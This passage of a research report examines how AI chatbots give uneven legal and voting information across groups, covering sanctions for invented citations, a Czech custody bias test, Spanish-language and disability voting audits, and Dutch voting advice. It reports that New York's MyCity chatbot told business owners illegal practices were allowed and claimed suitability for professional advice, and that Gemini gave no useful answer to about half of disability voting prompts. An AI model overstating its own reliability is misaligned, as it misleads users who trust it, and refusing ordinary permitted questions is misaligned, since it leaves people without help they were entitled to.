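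Lawyers can protect their clients from some of this because they usually put a client's account into standard English before filing it. In the court papers that a model summarizes, dialect will therefore appear mostly in testimony and in documents written by people without lawyers.

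## Legal help for people without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant, someone in a court case without a lawyer, has to find the relevant law, write the court papers and meet the deadlines alone. Chatbots can help with all of this, at any hour and at little or no cost. People also ask them about disputes that may never reach a court, such as a landlord's refusal to return a deposit. There is usually nobody with legal training to check the answers.

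*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) is a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. It cites a late-2024 UK survey in which about 8% of people had used a general-purpose LLM for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or taxes. In another survey, 17% had used one for legal advice and 45% said they were likely to in the future.

Many users give a chatbot too little information. In a Czech study that Sargeant describes, 70% of 3,847 questions to a legal chatbot contained no facts about the user's situation. Users also tend to trust the answers too much. In a small US study, 15 adults used Bard, an early Google chatbot, to respond to a fictional eviction notice. They did not notice that its answers included invented cases and referrals to organizations in the wrong area, and their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6.

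### The rise in self-represented lawsuits

The best recent figures come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented cases made up about 11% of civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners, for nearly two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* counted only self-represented plaintiffs and found a similar rise, from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% after it. Neither study covers state courts, which handle over 90% of US civil cases and where self-representation is common.

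The timing and the kinds of cases that increased both suggest that AI played a part. Self-representation rose sharply in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, and hardly at all in patent cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

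Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain the rise in self-representation as well as AI could. Debt is not a very convincing explanation, because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued. Nearly all the growth was among plaintiffs, and the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025 may have led more people to sue for themselves, but it cannot explain the increase from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024. The response also points out that AI detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, and that the benchmark for this detector did not include legal text. However, the detector raised only one false alarm in 800 older complaints, which suggests that it works reasonably well on legal text. AI probably contributed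 to the rise, but it is unclear how much.

### A Czech divorce with and without names

A chatbot can affect a legal dispute before anyone files a lawsuit, because people decide whether to settle partly based on what they expect a court to do. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested whether such expectations could depend on gender. They wrote two versions of a scenario about a divorcing Czech couple with children, covering the couple's incomes, debts, housing and parental leave. One version called the spouses Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2.

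The researchers then gave one spouse one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, a secret debt or violence toward the children. They told four models to apply Czech law and divide the parenting time. Each model answered every combination 20 times, for a total of 720 runs per model. The table shows the average percentage of parenting time that went to the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names |
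|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | +5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | +14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | −0.1 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but the names may not be the only reason. Eve, like Parent2, took the parental leave and earns less, which could affect the division of time whatever her gender. The last column therefore subtracts the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 from the gap between Eve and Adam. By this measure, the names had a large effect on Claude and none on Llama. Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more than it gave the neutral parent, but Llama gave her slightly less.

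Claude's gap comes entirely from four of the nine problems: violence toward the children, violence toward the other parent, controlling the children's contacts, and moving them to Prague without consent. When the problem was repeated violence toward the children, Claude gave Adam 8% of the time, Eve 67% and the neutral parents about 3% each. It was harsher on Eve for intravenous drug use, giving her 5% and Adam 19%.

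Giving a violent mother two-thirds of the time is so strange that the figure may be a recording error. A script extracted the ratios from the replies. If Claude wrote "70:30" with Adam's share first and the script recorded the 70 as Eve's, her result would be reversed. The figures for violence toward the other parent fit this explanation, since reversing Eve's 68% would give 32%, close to Parent2's 30%. The researchers generally did not keep the full replies, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

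The study is also limited because it covers one couple, always mentions Adam first, and uses small or older models. Depending on the model, 9% to 20% of runs produced no usable ratio. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did no significance tests, so the 5-point effects for GPT-5 nano and Gemini could be due to chance.

Even a real gap might partly reflect how courts decide cases. Czech law on parental care is gender-neutral, but mothers got sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that predicts better outcomes for mothers may be accurate, or it may reflect how courts used to decide. A father who takes its answer as a statement of his rights could settle for less time with his child than a judge would give him. Such gaps don't always favor women. With the models that Kearney and colleagues tested, women were less likely than men to be told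 that they qualified for government benefits.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In the fall of 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, run on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in early 2024 and found that it often told businesses that illegal practices were allowed. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) describes errors about housing vouchers, tips and cash, and *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes errors about firing workers.

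| Wrong answer | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|
| Landlords can reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers | Low-income tenants |
| Employers can take a share of workers' tips | Restaurant and other service workers |
| Employers can fire workers who complain about sexual harassment or don't disclose a pregnancy | Mostly women |
| Employers can fire workers who refuse to cut their dreadlocks | Mostly Black workers |
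| Businesses can refuse cash | Customers without a bank account |

In each case the user is a business owner, but the advice could harm the owner's workers or tenants, who may never know that a chatbot was involved. A counterfactual audit that varied the owner's race or gender could find no gap, even though the errors consistently favor owners. The news reports do not identify any business that followed the advice, so the harm remains hypothetical.

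Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that finding problems in use was a normal part of new technology. The city added a warning not to treat the replies as legal advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning also does little to protect a tenant whose landlord uses the chatbot, since only the landlord sees it.

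In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general, so more of its users would be residents asking for themselves. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it was still unreliable. The city agency in charge claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 when they counted all users' questions.

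The wording of a question may also have affected the answer. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but a detailed one when the auditors changed the ending to "5 year old kid". However, it also gave different answers when the auditors repeated the same question, so the word order may not have caused the difference. The auditors concluded that people with learning disabilities or limited English might be worse off. The audit did not test this, but it is plausible because other models' legal answers change with writing style.

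New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### What an invented case costs

Language models sometimes invent court cases that look real, and these errors harm some users much more than others. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 documents for lawyers and 1,000 for self-represented litigants, and 100 in each group cite an invented case. If the lawyers catch 90 of their 100 and the litigants catch 20, the lawyers submit 10 documents with a false citation and the litigants submit 80, even though the model's error rate was the same for both groups.

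Judges often give a warning before they impose sanctions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) describes a court that fined a Michigan defendant a few months after warning him to check his citations. In a case covered by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court excused a plaintiff whose brief had at least 17 fake cases, quotes or statements, but decided that the plaintiff deserved sanctions when a later motion contained 13 more.

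Other litigants have had to pay their opponents' legal costs. A California appeal court ordered a married couple to do so after they relied on nonexistent cases, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). A man in a dispute over a mother's estate must pay his sibling's legal fees because of six inaccurate citations, according to Mealey's *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors* (2026).

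People can lose their case over a faulty filing, which can be worse than a fine. In what appears to be the same estate dispute, the Arizona Court of Appeals treated the faulty brief as giving up every argument in the appeal and upheld the lower court's order. Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI errors lists a Georgia case in which the court imposed no fine but dismissed a self-represented litigant's action with prejudice, so they cannot file it again even if the claim is valid.

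Courts differ in how they respond to AI errors in filings by people without lawyers. In Mealey's report *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026), one state appeal court dismissed the case, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees and a third only gave a warning. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on people without lawyers. Lawyers can face much larger penalties. One in Alabama had to pay more than $55,000 in opponents' legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

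Fake citations can also hurt people who have a lawyer. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case in which the lawyers never checked their citations. The court permanently dismissed their clients' claims, partly because one of the clients may have helped produce the fake citations.

Sanctions reveal only the errors that reach a court and are noticed there. Sargeant counts at least 37 UK cases by April 2026 in which self-represented litigants had filed documents with invented citations. A tenant who misses a deadline because a chatbot didn't mention it may never appear in such a count. Sargeant also describes a 2024 test of four chatbots on English law, in which 25% of first answers were legally wrong, some because they left out time limits, and 21% referred to another country's law. The paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools, so people who could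 not afford it got worse advice. Newer chatbots may make fewer of these mistakes.

### What UK research has not measured

Sargeant's review covers 48 UK studies of AI in civil, family and administrative justice. Most focus on efficiency or on how well a tool does a task, and 26 do not consider the effects on users or groups. No study specific to UK justice has measured how AI-assisted processes affect individuals or how the effects differ across groups. For example, the Home Office tested two AI tools for asylum caseworkers and found inaccurate output in about 9% of cases, but the pilot was too small to show whether some groups of applicants were more affected.

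The gap exists partly because many legal problems never reach an adviser or a court, so they leave no record. Sargeant notes that the people worst served by the justice system are probably also the hardest to see in its data. Suppose half of one group of chatbot users give up after a bad answer and never file a case, but the rest win as often as users in another group. Court records would show the two groups doing equally well. These records also rarely show what the right outcome would have been, so it is hard to tell bias from a legally valid difference.

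Missing records make it very hard to measure outcomes, but researchers can still test a chatbot's replies. The Czech audit needed only an invented couple, and a British version could use an invented tenant. Researchers can also compare groups among people who do ask for help. Sargeant describes a 2021 study of an Australian tool, based on an older kind of language model, that sorted requests for free legal help by area of law. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.54 for seniors and 0.67 overall. The gap was wider within family law, at 0.55 against 0.79, so it was not only because seniors asked about harder areas of law.

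### Whether imperfect help is better than none

Many people would have no legal help without a chatbot, so one that is worse than a lawyer could still leave them better off. The evidence on outcomes is limited. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints that had typical features of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and certain favored words. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest, but courts dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Among the few cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won about 3 of 47 with flagged complaints and 28 of 333 with unflagged ones, which is too few to show a difference.

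The higher dismissal rate may mean that AI makes complaints worse. It may also mean that AI helps people file claims they would otherwise have dropped, including some weak ones. Someone who wins such a claim gains a great deal, while someone who loses has spent time and perhaps the $405 filing fee, and may face sanctions. Cohen-Sasson adds that getting a hearing can matter to people even if they lose.

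Georgetown Law's response argues that Shah and Levy's data show self-represented litigants losing less often and settling more often than before ChatGPT. A settlement can be a good result, but win rates don't include settlements. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of the cases, though, and Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that wins are still very rare. The extra cases do not seem to have slowed the courts so far, since about the same share of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as before.

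Better-off people may be gaining more access to the courts than poor people. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, granted to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's filing counts, this implies that filings with a waiver rose by about 30% and those without one by about 70%.

Tools built for a specific legal task may offer a better tradeoff. JusticeBot, which guides people in Québec through landlord-tenant disputes, uses fixed rules and past cases instead of generating text, so it cannot invent a citation. In surveys that Sargeant cites, 66% of users said it helped them understand their next steps, though this does not show that they got better results. The developers of Beagle+, a generative chatbot in British Columbia, report that its accuracy rose from about 70% on 42 difficult questions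 before launch to over 99% in 5,300 conversations that lawyers reviewed. Alaska's court system found this kind of checking hard to sustain and cut the test set for its own chatbot from 91 questions to 16.

The best test of whether imperfect help is better than none would be to offer a chatbot to a random half of a group of people who have no other help, then compare how the two halves' cases turn out. The nearest UK attempt is a trial of Caddy, an AI assistant for staff at Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. The trial randomly sent advisers' questions to either Caddy or a supervisor, so it compared two kinds of help rather than help with no help. The results published so far cover the advisers' experience but not what happened to the people they advised.

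## Voting information for Spanish speakers and disabled voters

Voting rules, like eviction rules, differ from state to state and have strict deadlines, and people usually look them up without a lawyer. AI answers about voting rules are easier to test, though, because most of the correct answers are on official websites and don't depend on the details of anyone's case.

In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a research lab, asked five models 25 questions about voting in Arizona in English and Spanish. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52% of the Spanish answers contained inaccuracies, compared with 43% of the English ones. Some of the Spanish answers were about other countries. One question concerned "federal only" voters, an Arizona category for people who have not documented their citizenship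 and can vote only in federal elections. In Spanish, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Claude 3 Opus suggested contacting the election authorities in the user's country, such as Mexico or Venezuela. With 125 answers per language, the gap of 9 percentage points could be due to chance, and all five models are now old.

### Ten states and 2,400 answers

De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research organization, ran a much larger test in June 2026. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 practical questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions about disputed claims, such as whether drop boxes are used for fraud. They put every question to six models in both languages and collected 1,800 answers to the practical questions and 600 to the leading ones.

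The researchers had used official sources to compile a full answer to each practical question, including deadlines and exceptions. An LLM compared the replies with these answers and flagged possible problems. Seven analysts then coded every reply, coding incomplete replies separately from outdated and wrong ones.

| Practical answers | English (%) | Spanish (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
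| Accurate and complete | 71 | 55 | −16 |
| Correct but incomplete | 17 | 27 | +10 |
| Outdated or wrong | 12 | 18 | +6 |

About 10 of the 16 points therefore come from omissions, and about 6 from outdated or wrong answers. The share of complete answers fell by about 23% in relative terms, not the "16 percent" given in the study's key findings.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe the gap as mainly a problem of omission. Omissions do make up most of the gap, partly because they are the more common failure in either language. But outdated and wrong answers increased almost as much in relative terms. They were 50% more common in Spanish than in English, compared with about 60% for incomplete answers.

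All six models did worse in Spanish, by very different amounts:

| Model | Complete in English (%) | Complete in Spanish (%) | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| Muse Spark | 61 | 38 | 23 |

The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the drops the study reports. Each model gave 150 practical answers per language, so the drops for GPT-5.5 and Grok could each be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why all six models did worse in Spanish.

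A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 got better answers than an English speaker using four of the other models, so the choice of chatbot mattered more than the language. De la Fuente and colleagues expect the gap between English and Spanish not to close on its own as models improve, because the models seem to have the knowledge but leave it out of their answers. The results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 was the best model in English and had the smallest gap, but Gemini was nearly as good in English and had one of the largest gaps.

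The study also compared models that consumers could use for free, and found some much better than others. GPT-5.5, the most expensive to run, was the most accurate, while DeepSeek, the cheapest, was among the least accurate. The study warns on this basis that voters who don't pay for a chatbot are more likely to get poor answers, but a comparison of free chatbots reveals little about how much a paid subscription would improve the answers.

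### How an omission can cost a vote

The question about voting by mail had the widest gap between English and Spanish answers that the study describes. In Spanish, 42% of the answers were complete (about 25 of 60), 35 points below the English figure (46 of 60). Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for only Arizona, and DeepSeek for only Colorado and Michigan.

Some replies in the study correctly said that people can vote by mail but left out the deadline for applying, so a voter in a state that sends ballots only to people who apply could end up without one. Others listed only some of the accepted forms of identification, so a voter with a different valid document could have concluded that they were not allowed to vote. Some did not mention provisional ballots, so a voter without the right identification might go home without knowing that they could vote that day and sort out the problem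 afterwards.

When a reply omits a step, checking it against the official page may not reveal the omission, and a follow-up question helps only if the user knows what to ask. Utah requires a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three other questions about voting by mail also called for this information, but only 9 of the 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. A user who didn't already know about the rule would probably not have learned of it from these answers.

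Not all the omissions were this serious. By the researchers' definition, an incomplete answer could lead to a failed attempt to vote, but they also write that some of the missing details were merely useful. They estimate that 12% of the English replies could seriously mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and wrong answers. The true figure is probably higher, but lower than the 29% of replies that had any fault.

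### Why Spanish answers were less complete

The Spanish replies were at least as long as the English ones, so the gap was not due to shorter replies. The models also did no better in states with more Spanish speakers. Minnesota had the widest gap of any state, with complete answers falling from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the best English results, but complete answers there fell from 82% to 57%.

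Some Spanish replies translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices, so a voter could take a ballot to the wrong building.

Another likely cause is that models sometimes answered without searching the web. Only a third of practical answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The study does not report how often practical answers lacked citations in each language, but for questions based on disputed claims, one in six Spanish replies linked to no source, compared with about 3% of English ones. If the practical answers followed a similar pattern, a developer could narrow the gap by making the model search the web for every question about voting, in any language.

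### A deadline that had changed

Some errors came from recent changes in state law. If the signature on an Arizona mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter can confirm that it is theirs. Voters used to have five business days after a federal election to do this, but House Bill 2785 temporarily changed the limit to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline, and 7 of the 12 answers to this question were outdated or wrong. For the election on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, the old rule would have given voters until Tuesday, November 10, but the real deadline was Sunday, November 8.

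Outdated answers can also make voting seem harder than it is. Since 2024, any adult US citizen has been able to witness a Minnesota absentee ballot, but models' answers often still included the old requirement that the witness be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. A student whose roommate is registered to vote in Wisconsin might wrongly conclude that the roommate can't be a witness.

These errors also affected English speakers. There were only six answers per language, so at least one of the seven faulty Arizona answers was in English. The models' overall scores for Arizona were fairly close together, which suggests that they all had trouble finding the current rules. In North Carolina, the best model gave complete answers 87% of the time and the worst 27%, so the information was available but some models did not use it. Clearer official web pages might fix the problem in Arizona,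 but the one in North Carolina is up to the developers.

### Why language mattered less for false claims

The models refuted false or misleading claims in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. With 300 replies per language, the true gap could range from about 3 points in favor of Spanish to 7 in favor of English, but a gap as large as 16 points is very unlikely.

One reason is that these claims are well known. Journalists have checked stories about hacked voting machines and noncitizen voters many times, and much the same correction applies in every state and every year. But a model explaining how to vote in Ohio after missing the deadline for changing an address has to find Ohio's current rule and its exceptions. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models did worse on claims that were harder to disprove, and warned that new or local rumors might get weaker answers. Five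 of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's mail ballots) in North Carolina. However, one of the study's questions on that subject refers to a real case of illegal collection in 2018, so a hedged answer may sometimes be accurate.

The scoring also exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of question. A reply to a false claim counted as a refutation if it rejected the claim, even if it left out everything else, whereas a practical reply had to include every important detail. If a practical reply had only needed to get the core of the answer right, the models would have scored about 88% in English and 82% in Spanish. That 6-point gap is still larger than the 2-point gap for false claims, but much smaller than the 16-point gap under the stricter scoring.

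The models' refutations were also less helpful in Spanish. The models referred users to official sources in 81% of English replies and 69% of Spanish ones, and they introduced new false claims about twice as often in Spanish, although this was rare in both languages.

### How exact the figures are

The researchers asked each model each question only once per language. This has little effect on the overall gap, because random differences between runs mostly cancel out over 900 pairs of answers. A simple calculation gives a range of about 12 to 20 points for the true gap, or somewhat wider because all six models answered the same questions. But a model's score for one state in one language is based on only 15 answers, and a second run could easily change it.

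The researchers chose the ten states partly because their voting rules had changed, were being contested in court or had caused controversy, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. It is less clear whether the language gap would be smaller elsewhere.

The team tested every model through a developer interface except Muse Spark. They typed the questions for that model into Meta's own chatbot by hand, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. The analysts could also see which language they were coding. They rechecked 300 replies with the largest differences between English and Spanish, which should have caught the worst inconsistencies.

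The Spanish questions in the test were written in clear, standard Spanish, without misspellings or the mixture of English and Spanish that many bilingual people use. The test also did not cover political opinions, where other tests have found that a model's answers vary with the user's earlier writing.

### Questions about voting with a disability

Disabled voters need information that other voters don't, such as whether a poll worker can bring a ballot to their car. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) tested five models in July 2024 on 77 prompts about voting with a disability. The researchers, from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote the prompts with advice from disability organizations. Excluding responses to a few prompts that imitated people trying to misuse the models, 61% of answers had at least one fault, over a third contained incorrect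 information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

The models were wrong in both directions, sometimes denying that an option existed and sometimes inventing one:

| Subject | What models answered | The facts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a ballot by email, fax or website | No state allows this for disabled voters (four of the five models) | Thirteen states allowed it for some disabled voters |
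| Curbside voting | All 50 states allow it (GPT-4); officials must provide it on request (Llama 2) | Only 27 states and Washington, DC, required or allowed it |
| Absentee ballots in Louisiana | Voters cannot receive one electronically (GPT-4 and Mixtral) | Disabled voters could get one by email |
| Access to polling places | The law requires every polling place to be accessible (at least 24 answers) | True, but many were not accessible in practice |

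Wrongly telling voters that an option exists can do more harm than wrongly telling them it doesn't, because they may not discover the mistake until it is too late. In Proof News' *AI Models Provide Inaccurate Information to Voters with Disabilities*, Isabel Linzer gives the example of a person who asks whether their state allows curbside voting, is wrongly told that it does, and goes to the polls on Election Day expecting to use it. Alabama banned curbside voting in 2021, but four of the five models answered that it was legal there.

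The answers about polling places describe what the law requires but omit that many polling places have barriers for disabled voters. In 2016, federal inspectors found at least one barrier at 83% of the 167 polling places they examined. A wheelchair user who learns only the legal requirements has no reason to call ahead or apply for a mail ballot.

Long answers were another problem. When the researchers asked whether someone in Medford, Massachusetts, could get help at the polling place, GPT-4 gave unrequested registration details, including a wrong deadline, and did not answer the question until its ninth sentence. Extra text is a nuisance for most readers, but it can make an answer unusable for a person who tires easily or has trouble processing text.

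The test had no comparison group, so it does not show that chatbots serve disabled people worse than others. Linzer and colleagues found almost no outright bias, and the models often expressed support for disability rights. The researchers also cite a February 2024 test of models from the same companies, in which about half of the answers to general questions about elections were inaccurate. That is higher than the share of disability answers with incorrect information, though the two tests used different questions and scoring.

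Disabled voters may still be at greater risk because they need more answers. If one answer in ten contains a serious mistake, whatever the subject, someone who has to ask only about the registration deadline has a 10% chance of getting an answer with a serious mistake. Someone who also has to ask about curbside voting, help with filling in the ballot and who may return it has a 34% chance of getting at least one such answer.

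The models in this test are well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones. De la Fuente and colleagues included no questions about disability in their English set, but some of their questions, such as whether another person may return a voter's ballot, matter especially to disabled voters. The models they tested often got that question wrong too, suggesting that anyone could return a ballot in states that restrict who may do so. A helper who relied on such an answer could face criminal penalties.

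### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Some people ask chatbots whom to vote for, and the advice may put supporters of particular parties at a disadvantage. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested this before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. It built voter profiles that matched the positions of different parties, using policy statements from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established Dutch voting aids that ask users about such statements and show which parties agree with them. The authority built 1,500 profiles, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It gave them to four chatbots, asked each chatbot for its top three parties and checked whether the advice fit the profile.

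The same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports shares of 30% for the PVV, a far-right party, and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, a green and left-wing alliance. The chatbots almost never put four smaller parties first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. They included DENK, which draws most of its support from Dutch people with a migrant background, and the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party.

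The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a "vacuum cleaner effect" in which the chatbots sent most left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing ones to the PVV, and hardly ever recommended parties in the center. They seem to have recognized roughly where a voter stood and then named the best-known party on that side. This would have given GroenLinks-PvdA supporters good advice but DENK supporters almost always bad advice.

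The profiles are simpler than real voters, who rarely agree with one party on everything and may prefer a large party because it is more likely to govern. Recommending a larger party that is close to the best match in its positions can therefore be reasonable. But the chatbots had no information that the voter cared about party size, and a method that almost never finds an exact match is of little use as a voting aid.

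Local elections may be harder still, since much less is written about local parties. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on a software company's blog, describes a second test by the authority before the March 2026 municipal elections. It reports that fewer than 1% of the recommendations from five chatbots named a local party, although such parties often win a large share of the vote. In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the responsible minister called AI voting aids unreliable even under strict instructions. The minister cited a report that one aid had recommended parties that were not standing in the municipality.

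### What developers have done

Before the 2024 US election, developers mostly tried to direct voters to other sources for election information. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Google planned to limit which election questions its chatbot would answer, and that Anthropic was testing a pop-up in Claude with a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting site. OpenAI had agreed to direct some questions to a site backed by state election officials.

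These measures worked inconsistently. Gemini gave no useful answer to 49% of the disability prompts, which helped it make fewer errors than any other model. But it refused to recommend a disability organization's website for one prompt and named several organizations for another. Researchers who use a developer interface also can't see every safeguard, because one of them, a pop-up, appears only in the app.

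The safeguards may also have worked less well in Spanish. After the 2024 test in Spanish, Anthropic told Proof News that it had adjusted its systems to better handle Spanish questions that should trigger the TurboVote pop-up. Before the adjustment, some Spanish speakers may have got a worse answer and no link to a better source.

For the 2026 elections, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, to improve their chatbots' answers. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their data in June and note that it may not fully reflect this work, so the answers could have improved by November. They also note that such partnerships focus on major national elections, which leaves primaries and local elections less protected. In the Netherlands, developers had said they would stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the data protection authority found that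 their measures to prevent this often failed.

### From a bad answer to a lost vote

All of these tests assessed answers, and none tracked whether the people who received them went on to vote. A bad answer leads to a lost vote only if an eligible person receives it, believes it, doesn't find the right information elsewhere, and as a result doesn't vote or has their ballot rejected. Nobody knows how often this happens.

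Suppose 100,000 people ask a practical question in each language, and one in 20 of those who get an outdated or wrong answer loses their vote because of it. At the error rates in the 2026 study, 600 English speakers and 900 Spanish speakers would lose their votes. If the figure were one in 1,000 instead, the numbers would be 12 and 18. The difference between the groups is 50% in both cases, but the harm could be serious or very small. Omissions would add to both numbers. The 50% difference also depends on both groups being equally likely to check the answer, and Spanish speakers may have fewer places to check it. In the 2024 test, the only two working links in Spanish answers led to pages in English.

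No published study seems to have identified a voter who lost their vote because of a chatbot, or estimated how many have. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, since few people would notice or report one. Election offices record why they reject a mail ballot, but not where a voter got the wrong deadline, and they have no record of people who stayed home because a chatbot didn't mention provisional ballots.

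There is equally little evidence that chatbots' voting advice has changed how people vote. D66, a centrist liberal party that the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes in the Dutch election, so the chatbots' advice did not decide the result. It could still have influenced some voters, particularly younger ones. The Dutch authority cites a survey in which 11% of people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

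A randomized trial could provide better evidence. Giving voters false information would be unethical, but researchers could offer a carefully checked chatbot to a random half of a group of Spanish-speaking voters. Suitable tools may already exist, since at least two Latino-focused organizations launched election chatbots in 2024. US states keep records of who voted, so the researchers could compare turnout in the two halves without relying on anyone's memory. Such a trial would measure how much good information helps. To estimate how much bad information harms, researchers could survey people whose ballots were rejected, or who tried to vote and couldn't, about where they had looked up the rules.

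## What the law requires in Europe and the United States

Few of the systems in the earlier cases had to meet a legal standard for serving different groups equally well. From December 2027, EU law will require checks for bias in certain high-risk systems, but this requirement probably won't cover most chatbots that people consult for themselves. US chatbot laws cover licensing, disclosure and crisis referrals, and contain almost nothing about differences between groups.

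### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places heavy duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a nonprofit's copy of the legal text, lists the uses that count. Three entries matter here:

- Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, or triage emergency patients.
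- Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.
- Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. It must also look for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, the data must also suit the place and setting of use. A provider therefore could not test a triage system for Polish hospitals only on American cases.

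The article sets no maximum gap between groups. If a provider found that its system under-triaged one group 3 percentage points more often than another, it would have to respond, but the article does not specify how far the provider must reduce the gap.

Before using these systems, public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups the systems could harm. The amended Act lets them reuse parts of their data protection assessments for this. The European digital rights network EDRi warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could narrow the assessment to privacy. If a triage system handles personal data properly but gives one group worse advice, a privacy assessment could easily miss the problem.

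### Where the boundary falls

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
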